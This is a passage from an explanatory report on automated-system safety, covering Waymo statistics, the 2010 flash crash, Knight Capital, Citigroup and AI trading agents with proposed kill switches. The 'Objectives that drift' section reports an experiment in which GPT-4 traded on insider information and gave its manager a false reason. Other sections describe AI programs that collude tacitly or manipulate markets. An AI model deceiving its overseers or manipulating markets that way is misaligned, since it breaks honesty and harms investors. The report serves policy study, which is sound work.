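Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. At least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and died after being struck by another vehicle. Waymo's car does not appear to have caused either death.

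If neither death counts and there were no others, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the national rate. If both count, the constant rises from 3 to 6.3 and the bound to 2.3, almost twice the national rate. A fair comparison that leaves them out must also leave similar deaths out of the human figures, which would lower the human rate. Waymo's cars therefore haven't yet driven enough miles to show that they cause fewer deaths, but the reduction in injuries makes it likely, because many of the same mistakes cause both.

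### How a safe fleet can repeat a dangerous mistake

A fleet's average injury-crash rate can be very good even if its cars handle one situation badly. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has 120 injury crashes, 80 percent fewer than the 600 human drivers would have over that distance. The cars also meet 200,000 stopped school buses a year and illegally pass one in every 1,000, or 200 in total. If one in 1,000 of these violations injures a child, they add 0.2 injury crashes a year, raising the total from 120 to 120.2.

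Nobody could detect the fault from those totals, and fixing it would barely improve them. Left unfixed, it would still injure a child every five years on average, and more often as the fleet grew. The cars could be much safer than human drivers overall but less safe than a careful human driver beside a school bus.

Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, and most of those cited for passing a school bus seem to learn from it. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so several can make the same mistake on the same day, as seven did in the Bay Area in May. A single update can correct a fault across the whole fleet or, like the August 2025 release, introduce a new one.

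This is why regulators can reasonably restrict a fleet with a good average safety record. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, the former chairman of the NTSB, argues for holding driverless cars to a higher standard than human drivers. But if regulators take the cars off the road altogether, some passengers will travel with human drivers who crash more often. California's order limits that risk because it applies only to motorways, where the fault is and the evidence of safety is weakest.

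### What a safety case has to show

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, deals with specific failures of this kind. Koopman led the work on its first draft. To follow the standard, a maker must write a safety case that covers a list of hazards and questions, including the work of remote staff. People independent of the developers must assess the safety case. The standard doesn't set a required mileage or crash rate, and US federal law does not require companies to follow it.

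The maker must also choose measurements, which UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators, that will show when a claim in the safety case is false. For a claim that the car stays stopped for school buses, a suitable indicator would be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters. If that number rises above the limit the maker has set, the maker must correct the car or the argument.

Such an indicator can produce a result much sooner than a count of deaths can. It takes 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that a car passes fewer than one bus in 10,000. A fleet that meets 5,000 buses a week would reach that total in six weeks. Waymo could publish the violation rate, which would be better evidence of whether the repair worked than the absence of citations.

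Waymo described its approach to a safety case in 2023. The main claim of such a case is that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The company divides the hazards into those from the design of the hardware and software, those from how the car drives, and those from daily operations. It has published the method but not the whole case, so outsiders can't see which claims it makes about school buses or what evidence it had that the November 2025 update worked.

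A safety case should include separate claims about remote staff, with evidence for each. If it relies on staff answering correctly, the company should measure how often they do, for example by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work. If it relies on them answering within seconds, the company needs to test that by simulating a day when traffic lights fail across a whole city.

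## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading programs send orders too fast for a person to advise them on each one, whereas a remote worker can advise a Waymo car that has stopped. In 2010 a program that followed fixed rules and sold futures without regard to price helped set off a crash in US shares that lasted about half an hour. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million when its program, which also followed fixed rules, made unwanted trades for 45 minutes.

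### The order book and races for microseconds

Exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are willing to deal and how much they want to trade. A limit order sets a price and waits in the book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at the best price available. Suppose the book has 500 shares for sale at $100.00 and 300 at $100.25. A market order to buy 600 shares takes all 500 at the lower price and 100 at the higher one, so the price rises by 25 cents. With fewer orders waiting, the same purchase would move the price further.

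Market makers keep buy and sell orders in the book at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* classes this as a passive strategy. Market makers avoid holding much for long because the price may turn against them. High-frequency firms now do much of the market making. A fund with a very large order usually gives it to an execution algorithm, which splits it into small pieces to move the price less.

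A market maker's orders go out of date whenever the price of something related changes. If share futures jump in Chicago, a share in London is briefly too cheap at its old price, and its market maker races to cancel the offer before other firms can buy. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, the messages include failed attempts to buy or cancel, so they show which firms lost each race as well as which won.

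The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, roughly one a minute, and the winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the runner-up's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that investors' trading costs would fall by 17 percent without the races, for example if exchanges held frequent auctions in which a microsecond's lead gave no advantage. The data are over ten years old, but firms have had a strong incentive to get faster since.

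### 6 May 2010

The main account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. Traders were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

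The company sold through an execution algorithm that targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, it had sold a similar quantity by combining manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. They soon held as much as they wanted and began to sell, often to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

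At that moment the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed this pause to prevent a chain reaction among stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. The pause starts when such orders would push the price beyond a fixed range, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price, and the E-mini soon began to rise. Five seconds was barely enough time for a person to read the screen, but it was long enough for other firms' programs to place orders to buy.

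CME Group, which runs the exchange, pointed out that the stock market had no such pause and kept falling. Many firms' stock-trading programs had shut down automatically because prices were moving so fast, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to restart them. Meanwhile, some sell orders could be filled only at placeholder prices that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

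### How volume and selling fed each other

The algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. But when high-frequency firms pass a contract among themselves, each trade adds to the volume without bringing in a buyer who will hold it.

Suppose other traders exchange 6,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. The volume in minute t is then

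V(t) = 6,000 + m × 0.09 × V(t−1).

The table shows how many contracts the algorithm sells if it starts after a minute of ordinary volume.

| Minute | Sold if each contract changes hands twice | Sold if each changes hands ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 540 |
| 2 | 637 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 655 | 1,463 |
| 4 | 658 | 1,857 |
| 5 | 658 | 2,211 |

Sales level off at once with two trades per contract, but with ten they would keep growing towards 5,400 a minute. Above about 11 trades per contract, they would grow without limit, because each contract sold would lead to the sale of more than one other. A minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute would have broken the loop.

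The real figures suggest that a loop of this kind operated, though they don't prove it. On the three previous days, about 5,900 E-mini contracts traded in an average minute. At that volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute. In its first 13 minutes on 6 May, it sold about 35,000, or 2,700 a minute. Some of the extra volume came from frightened investors and would have occurred anyway.

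The algorithm kept running until about 2:51 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts in less than six minutes, faster than before, while prices were rising. Fast selling alone can't explain the crash, because the market absorbed even faster selling once buyers had returned.

### Competing explanations

Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Many people nevertheless blamed high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines how those traders behaved. It covers more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that week and classes 16 of the most active as high-frequency traders. It compares second-by-second changes in their holdings with changes in price, and finds the same relationship during the crash as on the three days before.

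These 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. But in the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. Other traders bought most of the excess and probably sold shares at the same time to hedge, which would have spread the fall to the stock market.

On this evidence, high-frequency traders behaved as usual, but their usual behaviour could still do harm. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell sharply as they sold. No trader in the E-mini was obliged to keep buying, so investors had been relying on firms that could leave at any time.

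Accounts also differ on how aggressively the mutual fund company sold. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the data firm Nanex, which argued that the algorithm only placed limit orders and waited for buyers, and Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half its orders were market orders. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down, in which case bargain hunters in one market could no longer support prices in the other.

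In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Large orders to sell make other traders expect the price to fall, and the spoofer profits when they react. On the day of the crash, Sarao's program kept up to about $200 million of such orders just above the market price, at times a fifth or more of all visible orders to sell. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention.

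The authorities said he had contributed to the crash. His orders may well have discouraged buyers and left the market thinner. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without a similar crash. His guilty plea established that he broke the law, but the sale of 75,000 contracts fits the timing of the crash much better than his spoofing does.

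### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used an order router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's settled order against the firm, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from the router.

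Power Peg had contained a counter that stopped the router once it had bought or sold the full amount of a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, the firm wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

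A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth read the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it.

That server received only a small share of the orders, but it kept sending out new orders for each one. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

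Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. An internal system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limit, had no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't tell where the growing position came from.

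Knight's staff then made the problem worse. Because the trouble had begun on the day the new code went into use, they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working. This is often a sensible first step after a faulty update, but the new code was not at fault. Removing it left the old code active, and those seven servers began to run Power Peg too. If customer orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that could set off the fault rose from one in eight to all of them. Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect the router, so it went on trading while they looked for the cause.

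An automatic limit could have stopped the router before anyone had diagnosed the fault. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a program that enforced the $2 million limit would have stopped it in roughly one second. The real account also held other positions, but even a limit 50 times higher would have stopped the router within a minute.

The rule requiring such limits was already in force. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. The department had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a system had continued trading on test data. The loss might have prompted the firm to consider that question, but it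 fixed only that system. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to SEC (2013). By then it had merged with a competitor.

### Controls that act without a person

US and European regulators now rely on four kinds of control. The figures for price bands and market-wide halts apply to large US shares.

| Control | What triggers it | What it does |
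|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order or a firm's total exposure above a preset amount | Rejects the order before it reaches the exchange |
| Price band | A price 5 percent above or below the average of the last five minutes | Prevents trades outside the band, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt | A fall in the S&P 500 of 7, 13 or 20 percent from the previous close | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes at the first two levels, and for the rest of the day at the third |
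| Kill switch | A person's command or a preset limit | Cancels a firm's waiting orders and usually blocks new ones |

A pre-trade limit has to be automatic because it checks every order in the microseconds before it leaves the firm. The US rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed their credit or capital limits, have a clearly wrong price or size, or duplicate other orders. The check for duplicates matters for a failure like Knight's, in which each order was small and only the repetition was abnormal.

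Price bands replaced simpler pauses for individual shares in 2013. They protect against errors by any firm, including one whose own limits have failed, but they react only to prices. The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks involved, Knight did more than a fifth of the trading and helped move the price by more than 5 percent. In many of the other 79, a price band would probably have let Knight go on buying or selling.

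Market-wide halts existed in 2010, but the lowest threshold was then a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell slightly less than that. The S&P 500 fell by up to 8.6 percent, so the present rules would have halted the market. The halts start automatically so that nobody has to decide during a panic whether it is bad enough to stop trading. People then have 15 minutes to find out what happened and decide whether to buy. The present rules have halted trading on four days, all in March 2020.

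Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some funds stopped trading while the shares they held continued, and others continued while some of their shares had stopped, so market makers could not work out what the funds were worth. As a result, several large funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

EU law has explicitly required a kill switch since 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at every exchange immediately, and exchanges must be able to do it for them. The US has no equally explicit rule. Its futures regulator proposed one in 2015 but dropped it in 2020 in favour of broader principles. Many US exchanges nevertheless offer kill switches that brokers can set to act at a chosen limit.

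If a person has to press the kill switch, they must first notice the problem and be willing to stop a business that may be working well. EU rules require a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds, but Knight made about 7,400 trades in an average five seconds. A kill switch also can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought by then.

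### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business set out to sell a $58 million basket of shares. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, found that the trader typed into the field for the number of units instead of the value field, creating an order for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size (FCA, 2024).

Citigroup's software responded with 711 warnings in a single window that showed only the first 18 lines. The Bank of England, whose regulatory arm also investigated, reported that 65 were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all without scrolling down to read them, which the software allowed.

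The hard blocks in that window stopped $248 billion of the order, and Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion in all. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, about 24 times the amount intended, and the main Swedish share index had briefly fallen by about 8 percent. Two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of nearly £62 million. The firm's real-time monitoring was too slow to pass on its alerts, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*.

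A soft warning works only if the trader stops to think. Traders who often place large orders see many such warnings, nearly all of them harmless, and learn to click past them, as Knight's staff had learned to ignore their emails. Soft warnings are still useful because a customer may want a large order, but no customer wanted to sell $444 billion of shares that morning. Citigroup had no hard limit on the total value. Even a limit of $10 billion would have rejected the whole basket, while still allowing an order more than 170 times the size of the one intended.

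The execution algorithm reduced the damage because it was built to spread sales over the rest of the day. It had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion when the trader stopped it. The same mistake would have done much more damage if it had been sent to the mutual fund company's 2010 algorithm, which had no such schedule.

### The October 2025 liquidations

Large cryptocurrency exchanges operate day and night without the coordinated price bands and market-wide halts of the US stock market. They also lend heavily to their customers. A trader who puts up $1,000 as collateral may hold a position worth $10,000, and a 10 percent fall in the price wipes out the collateral. Shortly before that point, the exchange's software sells the position without anyone's approval. Exchanges call this liquidation, and they do it to avoid being left with the loss.

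Each forced sale can push the price low enough to exhaust the next trader's collateral. The loop resembles the one in 2010, except that the selling responds to a falling price instead of rising volume. A price floor could have restrained the mutual fund company's algorithm, but a liquidation program sells because the price has fallen.

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. US stock markets had already closed for the weekend, but cryptocurrency markets were open. Bitcoin, which had traded at around $122,000 earlier that day, fell below $105,000, and some smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It said the true total was probably higher, because some exchanges don't report every liquidation.

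USDe, a token designed to stay close to one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while trading much nearer a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own market's price, so the drop there caused people who had put up USDe to lose positions. Binance later compensated customers who had held USDe and two similar tokens with about $283 million.

The exchanges had an automatic control for such days, called auto-deleveraging, but it protected the exchanges themselves and did little to slow the fall. When there aren't enough buyers for liquidated positions and the exchange's reserve fund is running out, the software closes the positions of traders who are making a profit. Some of those traders were using a profitable bet against one coin to offset a loss on another. Closing the profitable bet left them exposed to that loss in a collapsing market.

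At most times of the trading day, a 14 percent fall in the S&P 500 would have triggered two market-wide halts. Bitcoin is far more volatile, so a sensible threshold would be higher, but even a short pause would have given traders time to add collateral and buyers time to arrive. The pause would have to cover every large exchange at once. If only one exchange stopped, the price would keep falling on the others, and by the time the exchange reopened, many of its customers might owe more than their collateral was worth. US stock exchanges halt together because one regulator can require it, whereas the largest cryptocurrency exchanges operate from several countries and answer to different regulators or, in some cases, to hardly any.

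## AI agents in trading and the proposed kill switches

Investigators of the 2010 crash found that the selling program followed a simple rule, which was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume at any price. A trading program with learned components may not follow any rule that investigators could state so simply. Few firms let such programs trade on their own, but central banks are studying what would happen if many did, and the Bank of England has raised the idea of a kill switch that could stop them across a whole market.

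### From fixed rules to learned strategies

A trading program can be trained by reinforcement learning, with profit as its reward. The simplest version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of what each action a is worth in each situation s. After every trade it updates the estimate:

new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,a) + α × [reward + δ × best Q(s′)].

Here α is the weight given to the latest result, δ is the weight given to later profits, and s′ is the situation that follows. If α is 0.1 and δ is 0, an action's estimated value falls from $50 to $35 after it loses $100. Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network, which is much harder to inspect.

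Newer AI agents are large language models with access to tools. A firm gives an agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent can read news, plan several steps and place orders. Many firms may build their agents on the same model.

### How far firms have gone

Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 answered in full. Of these, 80 percent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Forty-six percent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Only 2 percent, or about two firms, reported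 broad autonomy.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of surveyed firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. This is a share of firms, not of trading, and ten respondents accounted for 62 percent of the AI systems that firms rated highly material. A change of policy at one or two of those ten could therefore matter a good deal.

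JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report cited in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This restriction still allows learned execution, in which a person decides to sell a million shares and a program chooses when to sell them and in what pieces. In Hong Kong, 30 percent of firms surveyed by the securities regulator already use agents, including for some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*.

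The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited so far. It also warns that agents could do harm together even if each one works as intended. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

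### Similar models reacting alike

Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell £1 million of the same share, with either choice equally likely. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the typical imbalance between buying and selling, in millions of pounds, is

√(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ).

AI agents can create a large trading imbalance without anyone making a mistake. If the agents act independently, their trades largely cancel out and leave an imbalance of about £10 million. A correlation of only 0.2 raises it to £46 million, and identical agents produce £100 million.

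Shared suppliers could raise the correlation. In the UK survey, the three largest providers of AI models accounted for 54 percent of provider relationships, across all uses and not just trading. But firms give the same model different data and instructions, so those that share a supplier may still follow different strategies.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested language models in an experiment that other researchers had designed for human traders. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. The models relied mainly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people had. When explicitly told to maximise profit, however, they could be led to herd when herding was profitable.

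The experiment is good evidence about copying, but agents can also trade in the same direction without copying anyone. Participants in the experiment received different clues, whereas in a real market a hundred agents may read the same headline and draw the same conclusion.

Project Logos, which the Bank of England is working on with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, is better suited to that problem. Agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market so that researchers can study which features of an agent's design cause herding. A simulation can replay the same news while changing one feature at a time, which nobody can do in a live market. In April, after members of Parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, it told them that its tests would focus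 on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

### Collusion without communication

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a less visible kind of harm in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated market, a small number of traders have better information than others about an asset's value. Each of these informed traders is a Q-learning program that uses past prices but cannot communicate with its rivals. Competing hard quickly pushes the price towards the true value and leaves little profit, so each program earns more if they all trade less aggressively and the price stays wrong for longer. The programs learned to do this, and earned more than competing traders would.

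The programs came to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. In the first, a program learns that aggressive trading brings retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programs each earn $60 a round when both hold back and $50 when both compete. If one suddenly trades aggressively, it earns $75 that round, a gain of $15. If its rival then competes for three rounds, the first program earns $10 less in each, a total loss of $30, so holding back is more profitable. The programs cannot see each other's orders, but an unusual price is enough to trigger retaliation.

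The second way requires no strategy. A program that gets a few unlucky results from aggressive trading lowers its estimate of how profitable such trading is and stops trying it, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because the program keeps choosing that action and the results fall short. If several programs share this bias, they all trade too cautiously and profit from it together. The first way worked only when there was little random trading to obscure the price, but the second could also work in noisier markets.

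In both cases the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information. This behaviour would also be difficult to prosecute, because competition law in the EU and the United States generally prohibits agreements between rivals, and these programs have made none. A halt would not help either, because investors would pay slightly too much for years without a crash to trigger one.

### Withdrawal under stress

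In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Market makers already trade less when prices jump. A firm that will risk $100,000 on a typical one-minute move can hold $100 million of a share that moves 0.1 percent a minute, but only $25 million if the share moves 0.4 percent. When many firms cut back together, the same sale moves the price further, which gives them a reason to cut back again. Fixed-rule programs do this too, but when a market-making program has learned its behavior from data, its engineers may not know when it will stop trading, especially if that data came mostly from calm markets.

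Investors and depositors can withdraw as well, and learning can teach them to do it needlessly. Suppose ten programs each hold a share of a sound fund that can repay three of them without selling its assets cheaply. In this invented example, leaving always pays $90, while staying pays $105 if no more than three others leave and $60 if more do. The programs begin by choosing at random. The chance that at most three of the other nine leave is then about 25 percent, so staying earns an average of

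0.25 × 105 + 0.75 × 60 ≈ $71.

All ten programs therefore learn to leave and take $90, although each would have received $105 if all had stayed. A program that later tries staying is the only one to do so and gets $60, which reinforces leaving. If the fund could repay seven investors instead of three, the same programs would probably learn to stay.

In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Financial Policy Committee is concerned that AI agents could move deposits and investments even faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

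### Objectives that drift

An agent may also pursue a goal its owner did not want. In the best-known test, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had the language model GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and a colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that insider trading was forbidden, but in most runs it bought the shares and then gave its manager a different reason. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

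The experiment cannot show how often a current agent would do this, because GPT-4 is now an old model and the researchers designed the situation to elicit this behavior. But it does show that a written instruction is a weaker control than a pre-trade limit, which blocks an order regardless of the reason for it.

Drift can happen without deceit. Hall pointed out in a 2024 speech that a trading model might learn to amplify shocks because it profits from turbulence. Its owner would see good returns and have little reason to investigate.

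### What a simulated market leaves out

These experiments show that a mechanism can work, but not how often it would. Q-learning programs usually need a very large number of rounds to settle on a strategy, and the simulated market's rules stay the same throughout. In a real market, rivals arrive, firms replace their models and staff shut down programs that lose money, any of which could stop the programs from learning to collude. Tests of language models have another weakness. Their training data includes accounts of past crashes, so a model that behaves sensibly in a replay of the 2010 crash may only be drawing on descriptions of how it ended.

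Simulations of trading can also understate the risks. For example, they will probably leave out a cloud failure that disables half the agents at once. To learn how common such problems are in real markets, regulators would need records of which orders came from agents.

### Why approval of every action will not do

Simple arithmetic supports Breeden's doubts about keeping a human in the loop for every agent action. A person who takes a minute to check a proposed trade can approve 60 an hour. An agent that proposes a trade every two seconds produces 1,800 an hour, enough to occupy 30 people. They would soon be clicking through proposals as Citigroup's trader clicked through warnings. Hong Kong's regulator takes a similar view and wants controls in proportion to what an agent is allowed to do, instead of approval for each output. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses,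 but its list of these includes credit scoring and not trading.

She named three things to explore instead: whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether an agent's goals could include public policy objectives, and whether regulators need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" for the whole market. The last is a subject for research, and much would have to be worked out before it became a full proposal.

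### What a market-wide switch would need

A kill switch can't wait until someone has established that AI is to blame, since the staffs of the US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 crash. The switch could react to suspicious patterns, but dangerous events are rare and false alarms would outnumber them. Suppose a real cascade occurs once in five years, or about 1,250 trading days, and a detector catches 95 percent of cascades but also gives a false alarm on one day in 200. It would stop the market for no reason about six times for every real cascade. A trigger based on prices wouldn't require finding a cause, but US shares already have one. A new switch would add more in markets that lack such halts, like the UK government bond market, where dealers trade directly with customers.

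EU and UK rules already require firms to report which algorithm made or executed an investment decision, but the identification code does not show whether the algorithm learned its behaviour. The FCA plans a framework for agent identity and delegated authority, mainly for agents that act for customers, according to Legal 500. Even perfect labels would miss the most common arrangement in the UK survey, in which AI recommends and a person acts. Many traders could follow the same bad AI advice, and their orders would all still come from people.

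A company's shares may trade on several exchanges, while futures and options linked to them trade elsewhere, so halting one market may not stop trading in the others. When trading in E-mini stock-index futures paused in 2010, shares kept falling. A British regulator can order a halt in London but not in Chicago, so a kill switch for global markets would need agreements made in advance and someone able to act on them at any hour.

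**A plan for open positions.** Suppose an agent holds $500 million of shares for a firm and has sold $500 million of futures to protect against a fall in prices. It starts to close both positions, but the kill switch stops it after it has bought back half the futures and before it has sold any shares. The firm now has $250 million of unprotected shares and would lose $10 million on them if prices fell 4 percent.

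| What the switch does | Problem |
|---|---|
| Blocks all of an agent's orders | Leaves half-finished trades unprotected |
| Allows only orders that reduce a position | If most agents own the same shares, they can all sell but none can buy |
| Passes positions to people or a simple fixed-rule program | The firm needs staff who still know how to trade by hand |

The third option seems the safest, but it relies on a fallback that firms would have to pay for and practise, and staff would lose their skills as agents took over more of the work. NATS decided that this kind of manual capacity was not worth its cost.

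A kill switch that stops only AI agents could also leave sellers with almost no buyers, if the agents supply most of the buy orders and everyone else keeps trading. Something similar happened in 2010, when trading firms' programs shut down. Pausing all trading for a few minutes is cruder but safer, because it stops the sellers too.

### The case against new controls

In the speech that raised these dangers, Hall described agents as a "new age of delegation", with a new form of the old problem of representatives who don't do what their clients want. He recommends governance, transparency, accountability and making sure that agents comply with existing rules, and does not want new regulations. The FCA has not asked for new powers either. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on 12 sound practices for adopting AI, covering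 matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling.

This argument is persuasive for failures inside one firm, such as Knight Capital, which needed a working limit rather than a law about AI. It is less persuasive for herding and learned collusion, because a hundred firms can each follow all 12 practices and still sell at the same moment. In a February 2025 speech, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve described a scenario in which different firms tell their agents to maximise profit and the agents converge on manipulating the market.

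A halt can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On the first day, investors rushed to sell before the second limit, and the index reached it within minutes of trading resuming. Three days later the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators abandoned the system. The two limits were much too close together. The US limits are further apart, and none of the halts in March 2020 led to a second one on the same day. Software that takes the threshold into account can join such a rush faster than a person can, so the designers of any new switch would have to test it against agents that take the switch into account.

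Others expect AI to make markets more varied, since agents can study more data than people and are less prone to panic. Hansen and Lee's results give this some support. But variety depends on firms making different choices, and no single firm can see how similar its agents are to everyone else's. Regulators could measure this similarity if firms had to report which model each trading algorithm uses. Such reporting would cost far less than a kill switch, and nobody can tell whether a kill switch is needed without it.

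## Implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps

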